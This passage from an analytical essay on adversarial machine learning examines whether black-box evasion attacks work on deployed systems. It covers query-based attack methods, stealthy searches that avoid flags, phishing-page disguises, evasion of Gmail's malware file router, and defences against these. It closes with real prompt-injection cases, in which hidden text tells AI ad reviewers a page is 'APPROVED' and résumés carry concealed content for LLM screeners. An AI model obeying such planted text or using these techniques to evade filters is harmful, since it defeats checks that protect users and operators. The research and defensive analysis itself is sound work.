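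Whether a given chance is good enough depends on the cost of failure. If success is worth G to the attacker, failure costs L and the chance of success is p, a single try pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If an input has a 70% chance of working at the first attempt, the attacker can accept a loss from failure of up to 2.3 times the gain from success. At 10%, the loss has to be less than a ninth of the gain. A spammer loses almost nothing when a message is rejected, so a 10% chance is enough. A person who submits an altered passport photograph might risk prosecution and want much better odds.

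The average success rate is more useful to the operator, who faces many attackers. If a thousand people each send one altered picture and the average success rate is 10%, about a hundred pictures get through, even though no sender had good reason to expect success.

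## What repeated queries add, and what limits them

An attacker who can query the target first doesn't need a well-matched substitute, because the target's own answers show which changes help. Suppose the malware detector with 1,000 features reports its total for every file, and the attacker's file scores 5. The attacker raises one feature by 0.06 and submits the file again. The feature's weight is positive if the score rises to 5.006 and negative if it falls to 4.994. After one query per feature, the attacker knows which way to move each one and can deliver a file that scores −1.

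A detector that reports only "malicious" or "harmless" would return "malicious" for every one of those queries. To learn from verdicts alone, the attacker has to start close to the boundary, where a tiny change can flip the verdict. One way to get there is to blend the malicious file's features with those of a harmless file that scores −4. The attacker checks the halfway blend, then keeps halving the gap between the last blend labelled malicious and the last one labelled harmless. Eleven queries narrow the gap from 9 points to less than 0.005. Moving one feature of the last malicious blend by 0.06 then changes its score by 0.006, which flips the verdict if the move is in the right direction.

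Researchers call the first method a score-based attack and the second a decision-based attack. Suya and colleagues use feedback as one of four dimensions for sorting black-box attacks, but in this example the attacker needs only 11 extra queries when the score is hidden. Deep networks are harder to attack this way because their boundaries curve. A direction that works at one point is only roughly right at another, so the attacker has to keep measuring.

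### How the attacks search

A photograph can have more than 100,000 pixel values, so testing them one at a time would be slow. Many score-based attacks send copies of the picture with random patterns added and check how each pattern affects the model's confidence. Averaging the patterns, with more weight on the helpful ones, gives an estimate of the gradient. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues designed attacks for services that limit queries, return only some of the scores, or return only a label. They also made Google's image-labelling service output a category they chose.

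Decision-based attacks suit systems that give away less. The first one for deep networks, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes. Later attacks cut this by a factor of between ten and a thousand, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. One of the most economical is RayS, which works like this:

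1. Choose a pattern that says, for each pixel, whether to brighten or darken it.
2. Find out, by repeated halving, how strong the pattern must be before the verdict changes.
3. Reverse the pattern inside one rectangle of the picture and send one query at the current strength.
4. If the verdict is still wrong, search for a lower strength that also works. Otherwise, undo the reversal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other rectangles until the change is small enough.

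RayS typically needed 328 queries against a standard photograph classifier to reduce the change to 8/255 per pixel. HopSkipJump, which estimates the slope of the boundary from random probes, needed 3,591.

### Queries needed and queries allowed

Grosse and colleagues compared the budgets in their survey of 271 practitioners with the lowest query counts that a 2021 review had recorded for 11 black-box attacks. Two attacks needed fewer than 100 queries, eight needed 100 to 1,000, and one needed between 1,000 and 100,000. Grosse and colleagues say in their slides that these counts are "per attack point", so an attacker who needs 500 queries for one picture needs about 5,000 for ten.

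Adding up the budgets that are large enough gives the share of systems open to each kind of attack:

| Queries the attack needs | Budgets large enough | Share of all participants | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any above zero | 44.4% | 55% |
| 100 | 100 or more | 28.9% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 or more | 24.1% | 30% |
| 100,000 | More than 100,000 | 16.7% | 21% |

An attack that needs 500 queries falls between the second and third rows, at 24–29% of all participants. These figures probably include some systems open only to clients.

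Cutting the number of queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 raises the share of systems it can target by only about 12 percentage points, because more than half of the systems that allow at least 100 queries set no limit. Cutting it from 100 to one would add another 15.5 points. Attacks that need only a handful of queries therefore matter more than further reducing the number of queries in attacks that need hundreds.

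### Are the published counts realistic?

Most researchers test query-based attacks on a model running on their own computer. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) identifies several ways this makes an attack look more effective than it would be against a real service. Some papers alter the raw image, whereas a real service often receives a compressed file. Some alter the image after resizing it, which assumes the attacker knows the model's input size and leaves fewer pixels to search. At least one attack sends brightness values outside the valid range, which a real service would reject.

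To avoid these mistakes, the team built its own cloud service around three common image classifiers and attacked it with up to 1,000 queries per picture. They used three score-based attacks:

- The Square Attack, which alters square patches at random positions, succeeded less often than on a local model and needed more queries.
- The Bandits attack, which estimates the gradient and reuses information from earlier steps, did much worse than on a local model.
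- SimBA, which tries random directions and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct category, succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting.

Other studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a 2025 workshop version, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu and colleagues conclude that such attacks are less effective against cloud services than published papers suggest. Their criticism of the test methods is convincing, but the team ran the attacks against its own service and used Google's only to measure response times, so the results don't show how often the attacks would succeed against Google's.

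Time is a weaker obstacle. A cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take between 8 and 33 minutes. An attacker with a single picture can wait that long. Wu and colleagues also found that working on many pictures in parallel made the whole attack about five times faster, which matters to an attacker with thousands to alter.

Attackers who combine queries with substitute models can do far better. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 substitutes against Google's actual service. It changed the first label for 91 of 100 photographs, averaging 2.9 queries each. Changing the first label is the same generous criterion that Liang and Xiao used, and the attack needs substitutes that resemble the target. Still, a limit of 100 queries would hardly affect this attacker. The results from Wu and colleagues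 are better evidence about attackers who start with only the target's answers.

An attacker can also use the queries to build a substitute model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) explain how an attacker sends the target many inputs, trains a new model on its answers, and runs a white-box attack on the copy. This usually takes more queries. Of 40 papers on copying models that Grosse and colleagues tallied, 26 needed over 1,000 queries. But the attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the copy to prepare any number of altered inputs, although each one still has to transfer to the target.

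### What a query limit is worth

An operator can lower the number of queries allowed per account without retraining the model, and the change takes effect immediately.

How much a query limit helps depends mostly on how hard it is to open a new account. Suppose an attack needs 500 queries and the system allows 100 per account. The attacker needs five accounts, which are easy to get if signing up takes only an email address. If an identity check allows three attempts per applicant, the same attack needs 167 applicants, each with documents that the system will accept. The second limit is much stronger, partly because it is lower but mainly because identities are hard to obtain.

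A query limit must be high enough for honest users. Few people need to verify their identity more than three times, but a shop that pays for image labelling may have 50,000 products to label. A limit also doesn't help against an attacker who can test files on a private copy of the classifier.

### When some queries cost more than others

An operator can also penalise suspicious queries instead of limiting all of them. On a social network, uploading a holiday photograph has no consequences, but uploading one that the filter labels as pornography may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

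cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag).

A query counts as flagged if the model puts it in the category that the attacker wants to escape. In tests, at least half of the queries in every existing decision-based attack were flagged, including 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack. Such a high share is hard to avoid, because a random probe near the boundary is about equally likely to land on either side. Score-based attacks are flagged even more often because they typically start from the forbidden picture itself, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

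Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker searches for the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies along a path of 1,000 small steps from an acceptable picture to a forbidden one. Repeated halving finds it in about 10 queries, but about five of them get flagged. Moving one step at a time from the acceptable end may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A compromise is to move about 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last stretch one step at a time. That takes at most about 64 queries and two flags.

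(The puzzle behind this asks how to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall without breaking many eggs.)

The new attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, while total queries rose by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.4. The stealthiest versions of attacks that minimise the straight-line size of the change needed at least 350 times as many queries in total, and in one case about 1,400 times as many.

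They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and other adult content, using 200 pictures:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

These numbers are typical for a single picture, and the changes were noticeable, at about an eighth of the brightness range. The detector itself didn't penalise flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated the number of accounts from Meta's published rules, under which seven violations bring a one-day ban on posting. They assumed that every flagged picture counts as a violation and that the attacker then moves to a new account. Ready-made accounts are for sale, so needing even 25 might not deter someone with one valuable picture, but a spammer with thousands would find the cost much harder to bear.

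The stealthy attacks have a different weakness, which is that they barely limit the number of unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) illustrates this with X, formerly Twitter, where an account can post 2,400 times a day. The paper assumes a ban after ten violations. An ordinary decision-based attack, with half its queries flagged, would lose its account after about 20 posts. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would get ten accounts banned, while the unflagged ones would take roughly 400 accounts to post in a day, or more than a year with a single account. A daily limit that no ordinary user would notice can therefore stop an attack designed to avoid flags.

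Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that take both flagged and ordinary queries into account. If a flagged query counts nine times as much as an ordinary one, their search tests a point one-tenth of the way from the acceptable end to the flagged end, instead of halfway. The search becomes repeated halving as the two kinds of query approach counting equally, and becomes the step-by-step search as flagged queries count for far more. They also estimate the boundary's slope from a point slightly inside the acceptable region, so fewer of the random probes get flagged, and they give more weight to those that do.

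The improvement over earlier attacks reached 40% in some settings but was small when a flagged query cost only two or five times as much as an ordinary one. The researchers tested these attacks on standard image models with assumed costs, not on X. Neither they nor Debenedetti and colleagues tried to evade defences that detect long runs of similar pictures, which a step-by-step search produces.

### The 2021 anti-phishing contest

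Many of these attacks start with little knowledge of what the model looks for. People who know the subject can sometimes succeed with far fewer queries. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), from the security company CUJO AI, reports on a contest in which participants had to disguise ten phishing pages, which are imitation websites used to steal passwords. The company supplied seven detection models of increasing difficulty. Each disguised page had to look exactly the same as the original in a browser, and each model had to give it a phishing probability below 0.1.

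A page that fooled one model earned a point, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team that had made fewer calls to the models, and submitting all ten pages to all seven models once took 70 calls. Four of the nine participants got full marks:

| Place | Score | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70 | 320 |
| 2nd | 70 | 343 |
| 3rd | 70 | 608 |
| 4th | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9th | 3 | 110,222 |

The winner averaged fewer than five calls for each combination of page and model, including the final submission. The last-place participant made over 300 times as many calls and earned three points, so making more queries did not make up for a weak approach.

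The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, considered copying the models, but a rival had already scored 70 with 343 queries, and copying would have taken too many to compete. They relied instead on their knowledge of phishing and some luck. They submitted ordinary web pages to see which ones the models accepted, and an almost empty page to check whether the code that would unpack the disguise was itself flagged. From the results, they guessed that the models were sensitive to the number of HTML tags and the mix of characters. Their solution encoded the phishing page as a string of letters and digits, scattered it through a passage from the Bible, and rebuilt the original when the page opened.

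Ryan Reeves, who came third, found that Adobe's home page passed all seven models, then hid the phishing content inside a copy of it.

The contest was easier for attackers than many real systems, since the models returned probabilities and nobody lost an account for submitting a phishing page. But once the winning team had found a disguise, it worked on all ten pages with little adjustment, whereas a query-based image attack usually has to start again with each picture. *Raze to the ground* describes an automated attack that badly damaged the performance of leading phishing detectors with just 30 queries, by choosing among changes that leave the page's appearance and function intact.

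Query counts don't measure the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found from the contest's history that the winning team was the last of the top four to submit a solution, while the third-placed entrant, who used almost twice as many queries, was the first. For a criminal whose phishing page may soon be taken down, the faster method could easily be better. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about how the system worked, had needed about 5,000 calls and expected a full score to take a few days of intense effort.

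## Whether fooling the model defeats the system

Premise 4 is that fooling the model achieves the attacker's aim. In a deployed system, the model is usually one step among several. A rule may discard the input before the model runs, another model may also examine it, and a person may later reverse the decision. Grosse and colleagues point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are part of larger pipelines.

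How much an error matters depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose a spam filter has four layers, any of which can block a message, and each layer independently misses 20% of spam. A spam message gets past all four with a chance of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A spammer who finds a way to fool the last layer every time raises that to 0.2³, or 0.8%. The attack on the last model works perfectly, and the filter still blocks 99.2% of the spam. (Real layers tend to miss some of the same messages, so a real filter would do worse than this.)

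Now suppose that a model decides which of several scanners will examine a file. The right scanner catches 95% of malicious files and the wrong one catches half. An attacker who gets the model to choose wrongly for 90% of files gets

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 45.5%

of them through, compared with 5% before. This model never judges whether a file is malicious, but its errors keep files away from the scanner that would have caught them.

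### Facebook's spam detection

Facebook's spam detector resembles the four-layer filter. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, describe four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker must get past every layer, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions do, with huge effort.

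Most research on attacks would apply only to part of such a system. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of them considered only deep learning. An altered image that fools a deep network doesn't help the attacker get past an earlier rule, such as one that stops new accounts from posting a hundred links an hour.

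Facebook also tries to make spam unprofitable. In a talk reported by Facebook (2015), the engineering manager Jonathan Gross said that changes to the product often work better than spam classifiers. The company had made developer accounts scarce, required additional verification, and worked on detecting spam sooner. Faster detection helps because a post that passes the classifier but is removed ten minutes later earns the spammer very little.

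Both accounts are decent evidence that a spammer faces much more than one model, but neither gives a success rate for each layer, so they can't show how much protection each layer adds.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

For cars, researchers have directly measured the gap between fooling the model and fooling the system. Many new cars use a camera to recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could hide signs from four commercial car models. They presented the results at the security conference NDSS in February 2025.

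The team used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the stickers on two public substitute models, using three published attacks. The five functions, two models and three attacks gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past each sign three times.

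Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfers between academic models. Both successes were against one car's stop sign function, and that car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. One attack had a published transfer rate of 89.8% and had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

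The two successful combinations worked on all three drives, though, and the attacks they used had published transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%. So at least one function in a commercial car was easier to fool than the academic models. Wang and colleagues couldn't find out why, because the car's software is closed.

The many failures may be partly because some cars remember the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars stored the sign and its location until they passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work the whole time the car could detect the sign, whereas a single false detection is enough to make the car display a sign that isn't there.

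Suppose the approach includes m such moments and the attack works at each one independently with probability x. Faking a sign then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, the earlier formula for repeated attempts, while hiding one succeeds with probability xᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, faking succeeds 97% of the time and hiding 3%, even though the model is equally easy to fool in both cases.

Wang and colleagues applied versions of these formulas to measurements on academic models. The average success rate of hiding attacks prepared on a substitute fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Even with white-box access, the success rate of one attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another from 87.1% to 45.1%. An attack that faked a stop sign reached 64.2% without white-box access. The team tried only hiding attacks on the real cars, so the 6.67% figure does not cover fake signs, which may be more dangerous.

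These moments, like neighbouring video frames, aren't really independent, so the formulas probably exaggerate the effect. The stored detections also can't explain the whole result, because the car that the stickers fooled stored detections, while the other car with a stop sign function didn't and resisted all six combinations.

Hiding attacks might work better on an ordinary road than they did in this test. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more time than usual to detect each sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

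A driver can still see a stop sign that a sticker keeps the car from detecting. The attack is more serious if the driver relies on the car's display to notice signs or if the car responds to signs automatically.

### Gmail's file router

Gmail's malware detection includes a model that chooses scanners, like the one in the second example above. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) studies what happens when an attacker fools that model.

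Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail checks a file for signs of known malware, identifies its type, and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools that identifies types is a neural network called Magika. Google says Magika allows it to send 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents than its older rules did.

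Anyone can send an attachment to a Gmail address, so outsiders control Magika's input. Google had published the model, including its parameters, with a warning that it was not designed to resist adversarial examples. The researchers sent a few samples through Gmail and found that Gmail's copy of the model behaved like the published version. They could therefore use their own computers to prepare a white-box attack.

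Nasr and colleagues first tested 1,130 files of 113 types without requiring the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes misled Magika about 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and allowed only changes that kept the file valid. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and the attack always succeeded when the number of bytes was unlimited.

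Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Changing 13 bytes therefore alters almost 1% of what the model uses, even though the file may be several megabytes long. That proportion is in line with other adversarial attacks.

The 90% measures how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often Gmail delivered malware. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to a second account of their own, with the Gmail team's permission, and Gmail delivered it.

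This success depended on three conditions. The team chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so the check for known malware would not stop it. The file also had to mislead the older tools for identifying file types. Finally, it had to be sent without its ".pdf" ending. Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output, which protected it against the most obvious version of the attack.

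The missing ending can also hinder the attacker after delivery, because the recipient's device may be unable to open the file. The test file opened normally on one version of Ubuntu, a Linux system, but other systems handle such files differently, and some people may hesitate to open them. Nasr and colleagues checked only the files in their demonstration to confirm that the malicious function survived. The test shows that misleading one model can help get malware delivered, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

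### Making the deployed model different from the published one

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that would leave the attacker with only a transfer attack. They gave the attacker generous resources: the published design and training code, and 20 million files similar to Google's training data. They tried six changes:

| Change | Effect on the attack | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a different random start | Success with 10 bytes fell from 90% to 35% | Several substitutes brought it close to the original rate |
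| Use a different network design | Lower success with one substitute | Substitutes with varied designs worked better |
| Read slightly different parts of the file | Much lower success with one substitute | Enough substitutes raised it above 90% |
| Train the deployed model on adversarial examples | Better resistance to small changes | Larger changes still worked, and accuracy on ordinary files fell |
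| Train the published model to have different gradients from the deployed one | Lower success with one substitute | More substitutes restored much of the attack's success |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes | Some accuracy lost, and direct attacks could still work |

The first row shows how much the attacker had gained from having an exact copy. Two models with the same design and similar data still differ if their training starts from different random numbers, and most alterations prepared on one failed on the other. Using several substitutes helped a great deal, as it had in the earlier tests on images.

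Training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Even a drop of two percentage points matters to a service that checks attachments for a very large number of people. Once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

Google deployed the last change in the table. Before the model reads a file, software scrambles the bytes using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but an edit that misleads them becomes a different edit when the real key scrambles the file. More rounds scramble the bytes more thoroughly, but they made the model much less accurate.

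The 20% figure comes from an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, because changing many bytes at random also sometimes makes the model misclassify a file. The defence adds less than a microsecond per file, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work against Gmail.

The rate could still be higher than 20%. Changes to an image have to be small so that people don't notice them, but nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so an attacker could change more than 50 of them, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who obtained the deployed model and its key could also attack it directly, and one who could make a very large number of queries might be able to as well. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how much malware would get through.

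### The systems argument

Some security researchers think the field has concentrated on the wrong attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked that security papers base their assumptions on at least one real system, and ideally on attacks people had carried out. Their example was spammers who misspell the words a filter associates with spam.

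*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Microsoft team with full access examined deployed systems with millions of users. The team similarly concluded that the adversarial examples most papers study are not a significant concern in practice, because most attackers can't make such fine adjustments to a model's input, and those who can don't need to keep the changes small.

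Evtimov and colleagues' own attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They also found that physical objects designed to fool a vision model worked in some video frames and failed in others. An operator could treat such failures as a warning and stop answering after several suspicious inputs. In this view, an imperfect defence is enough if it makes an attack not worth the effort. They give no success rates and don't name the systems, so it is hard to know how far their experience generalises.

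Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, add that the access many papers assume would itself be a security failure. They illustrate this with a published attack on a model that a hospital uses to flag staff who open patients' records without a good reason. In the attack, a doctor or nurse first opens other records, chosen so that the model doesn't flag the one they want.

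To choose those records, the employee needs the model's parameters and at least part of the hospital's access log. One week of the log contains about 82,500 entries, and in the partial-knowledge version of the attack, the attacker has 30% of them, or roughly 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. That is a low estimate, since staff may open several records per patient and notice what their colleagues do, but even ten times as many would be far too few. Someone in the IT department might have the whole log and the model, but could probably switch off or bypass the detector. The hospital would do better to restrict access to the log than to make the model more robust.

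Eykholt and colleagues also argue that operators can often notice an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. They tested this on a small image classifier with a monitor that compared each new query with the previous 50. Without the monitor, a query-based attack succeeded in all 100 trials. With it, the attack succeeded in only 24 before the monitor raised an alert, and in 13 if the classifier had also been through adversarial training. An attacker could avoid detection by sending enough harmless queries between the attack queries, but this made the attack slower and more expensive.

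The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 pictures and voice recordings from three public datasets. Real traffic could cause some, since people often upload the same popular picture or resend a photograph after cropping it.

Eykholt and colleagues concede that the system does need a robust model if an attacker arrives with a finished adversarial input. They also accept that monitoring can't stop someone who uses harmless-looking queries to train a substitute model and prepares the attack elsewhere.

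### Why the Gmail attack needed no special access

The Gmail attack is a case of this kind. Sending an email requires no stolen password or help from an insider. The researchers prepared the attack on their own computers, so Gmail had no queries to monitor. The hospital could fix its problem by restricting access, but Gmail can't refuse attachments from strangers without becoming useless to many people.

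Publishing the model may have contributed to the security failure, but keeping its parameters secret was not enough to prevent one. Evtimov and colleagues had warned that releasing a model's parameters makes stronger attacks possible, and the drop from 90% to 35% for a retrained copy supports them. Several substitutes, however, recovered most of that loss. They benefited from the published design and a large collection of similar files, so an attacker might do considerably worse against a model that a company had never described. But companies can't always keep a model private, as the extraction of Google's nudity detector from a phone showed.

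The systems argument also helps explain why the attack worked. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary code combined the outputs of several models, and that one model's failure could spread to later models. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix such flaws. A longer chain of models can weaken a system if an early model decides which later checks run. It can also slow repairs. Evtimov and colleagues saw vulnerable models stay in use for long periods because other software depended on their outputs.

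Google's remedy also took the systems approach. Nasr and colleagues tried to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, rather than impossible to fool.

The objection about access is therefore convincing for systems like the hospital's and for the quarter of systems in the practitioner survey that gave outsiders no access. It is much weaker for filters that have to accept files from strangers. For those filters, premise 4 depends on the model's place in the system. Fooling one layer of Facebook's spam detector usually achieves little, because the other layers can still block the message, but fooling a model that assigns files to scanners can achieve much more.

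An outsider may not know which kind of system they face. Nasr and colleagues worked with Gmail's researchers to build their malware samples, whereas a criminal would have to find the rule about file names and any other checks by trial and error.

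## Whether attackers use the channels that are open

The Gmail test shows what an attacker could do, and premise 5 is that attackers would choose to do it over the other methods open to them. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this, at least for the calculated inputs that most researchers study. They argue that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence works by increasing the resources an attack needs. A real attacker therefore takes the route that needs the fewest, which seldom involves calculating gradients. They trace their paper to a research seminar in July 2022, where attendees from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess.

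Suppose a phishing page earns a criminal $1,000 if it gets past a detector. A crude trick costs $20 of effort and works 30% of the time, while a calculated attack costs $700 and works 90% of the time. For a single page, the average profit is

0.3 × 1,000 − 20 = $280 for the crude trick, and

0.9 × 1,000 − 700 = $200 for the calculated attack.

For a single page, the crude trick is the criminal's better choice. But if the calculated attack works on ten pages for the same $700, it earns $8,300, compared with $2,800 for the crude trick. The economic argument for crude tricks is therefore stronger for one-off attacks than for attacks at scale, and it weakens as calculated attacks get cheaper. Hardly anyone has measured the real costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found only three papers in their review that gave a cost in dollars, and none that counted people's working time.

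### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. For example, if an attacker removes a company's logo from a page, a detector that identifies brands by their logos has nothing to match.

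This is the best direct evidence for their position, but it comes from pages that the detector could not classify confidently, and the most successful attacks may not be among them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a page with the websites of known brands and calculates a confidence level that the page imitates one of them. It blocks the page if confidence is high and treats it as harmless if confidence is low. Pages in the middle go into a queue for human inspection, and users can still open them in the meantime.

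An attacker who calculated a change well would aim for low confidence that the page is malicious, as the attacker in Biggio and colleagues' paper does, and such a page would never enter the queue. A sample of uncertain pages can therefore show that crude tricks partly work, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

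Victims may also notice crude tricks, a risk that query counts don't measure. Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of pages that had fallen in the middle range and found most of them poorly made. They showed some to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. A criminal who wants to fool both the detector and the victim therefore has a reason to put more effort into a subtler change.

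### What practitioners had noticed

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. 24 of them (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened:

| Description | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
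| No usable description | 9 |

Three participants (2.1%) reported evasion. One case came from recruitment, where users sent spam to improve their job search. The other two were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Excluding those two lowers the confirmed share to 0.7%. If all nine unusable answers were also about evasion, the original three cases and those nine would make up 8.6% of participants.

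At least one more case turned up in answers to a question about privacy attacks. A participant had seen users try out different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam models, then share the results so that others could get past them. This is query-based evasion done by hand, but Grosse and colleagues didn't include it in the three.

About 40% of participants worked for organisations that were still starting to develop models or getting them into production, so many of these organisations had few models in use to attack. The larger survey of 271 practitioners might have given a better figure, but Grosse and colleagues could not use its question about noticing attacks.

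### The cases in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS publishes case studies alongside its list of techniques. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. It excludes cases with no detailed second source and those that involved only human effort.

Five of the eight are evasion attacks as defined here. Two of these were academic experiments, one with a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition and the other with a sound that fools a system for recognising speakers. In two more, researchers attacked commercial products and told the companies:

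- Cylance's malware detector had a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product and copied strings from it into malicious files, which the detector then accepted. Raff and colleagues point out that this rediscovered an old attack on spam filters, in which the spammer adds innocent words.
- Proofpoint's spam filter left information about its decisions in the emails it processed. Researchers used this to train a substitute model and prepared a transfer attack on it. The attack left other parts of the filter untouched.

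The fifth was a crime in China, where fraudsters turned stolen photographs of other people into deepfakes that responded like a live person. A government tax office's face recognition system accepted the deepfakes, and the fraudsters obtained $77 million through false invoices. Nothing in the account suggests that they calculated an adversarial change to the images. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints, or registering in person for a cryptographic key, would have been a better safeguard than a more robust face recognition model.

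The remaining three cases involved copied or leaked data and models. So the collection, which is often cited as evidence of real attacks, contained one case of criminal evasion, which was fairly simple.

### Hidden text since 2025

Attackers have an easier method against language models, since anyone can hide a sentence in a document. As argued earlier, injected text counts as evasion when the harm comes from a misclassification. By that standard, there is now plenty of evidence that people attempt evasion, but much less that they succeed.

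In December 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the clearest commercial attempt. A scam page advertising military glasses had a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code also contained hidden text meant for any AI system that reviewed advertisements. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and it repeated the word "APPROVED". The scammers made 24 attempts on the page, hiding the text in different ways, such as shrinking it to nothing or placing it far off the screen, and they labelled some of the methods in the code. An attacker who gets no feedback can therefore try many methods in one submission.

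Palo Alto Networks researchers know of no confirmed case of this working against an ad checker in use, though the company calls it a bypass of AI ad review in one heading.

Job applicants use the same channel. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes hidden text from real résumés, mostly white letters on a white background. One applicant hid a long list of skills, another hid the job's requirements, and another hid a professional certificate. These additions contain no instructions, so they might work on an old keyword filter as well as on a language model, and the applicant doesn't need to know which one the employer uses.

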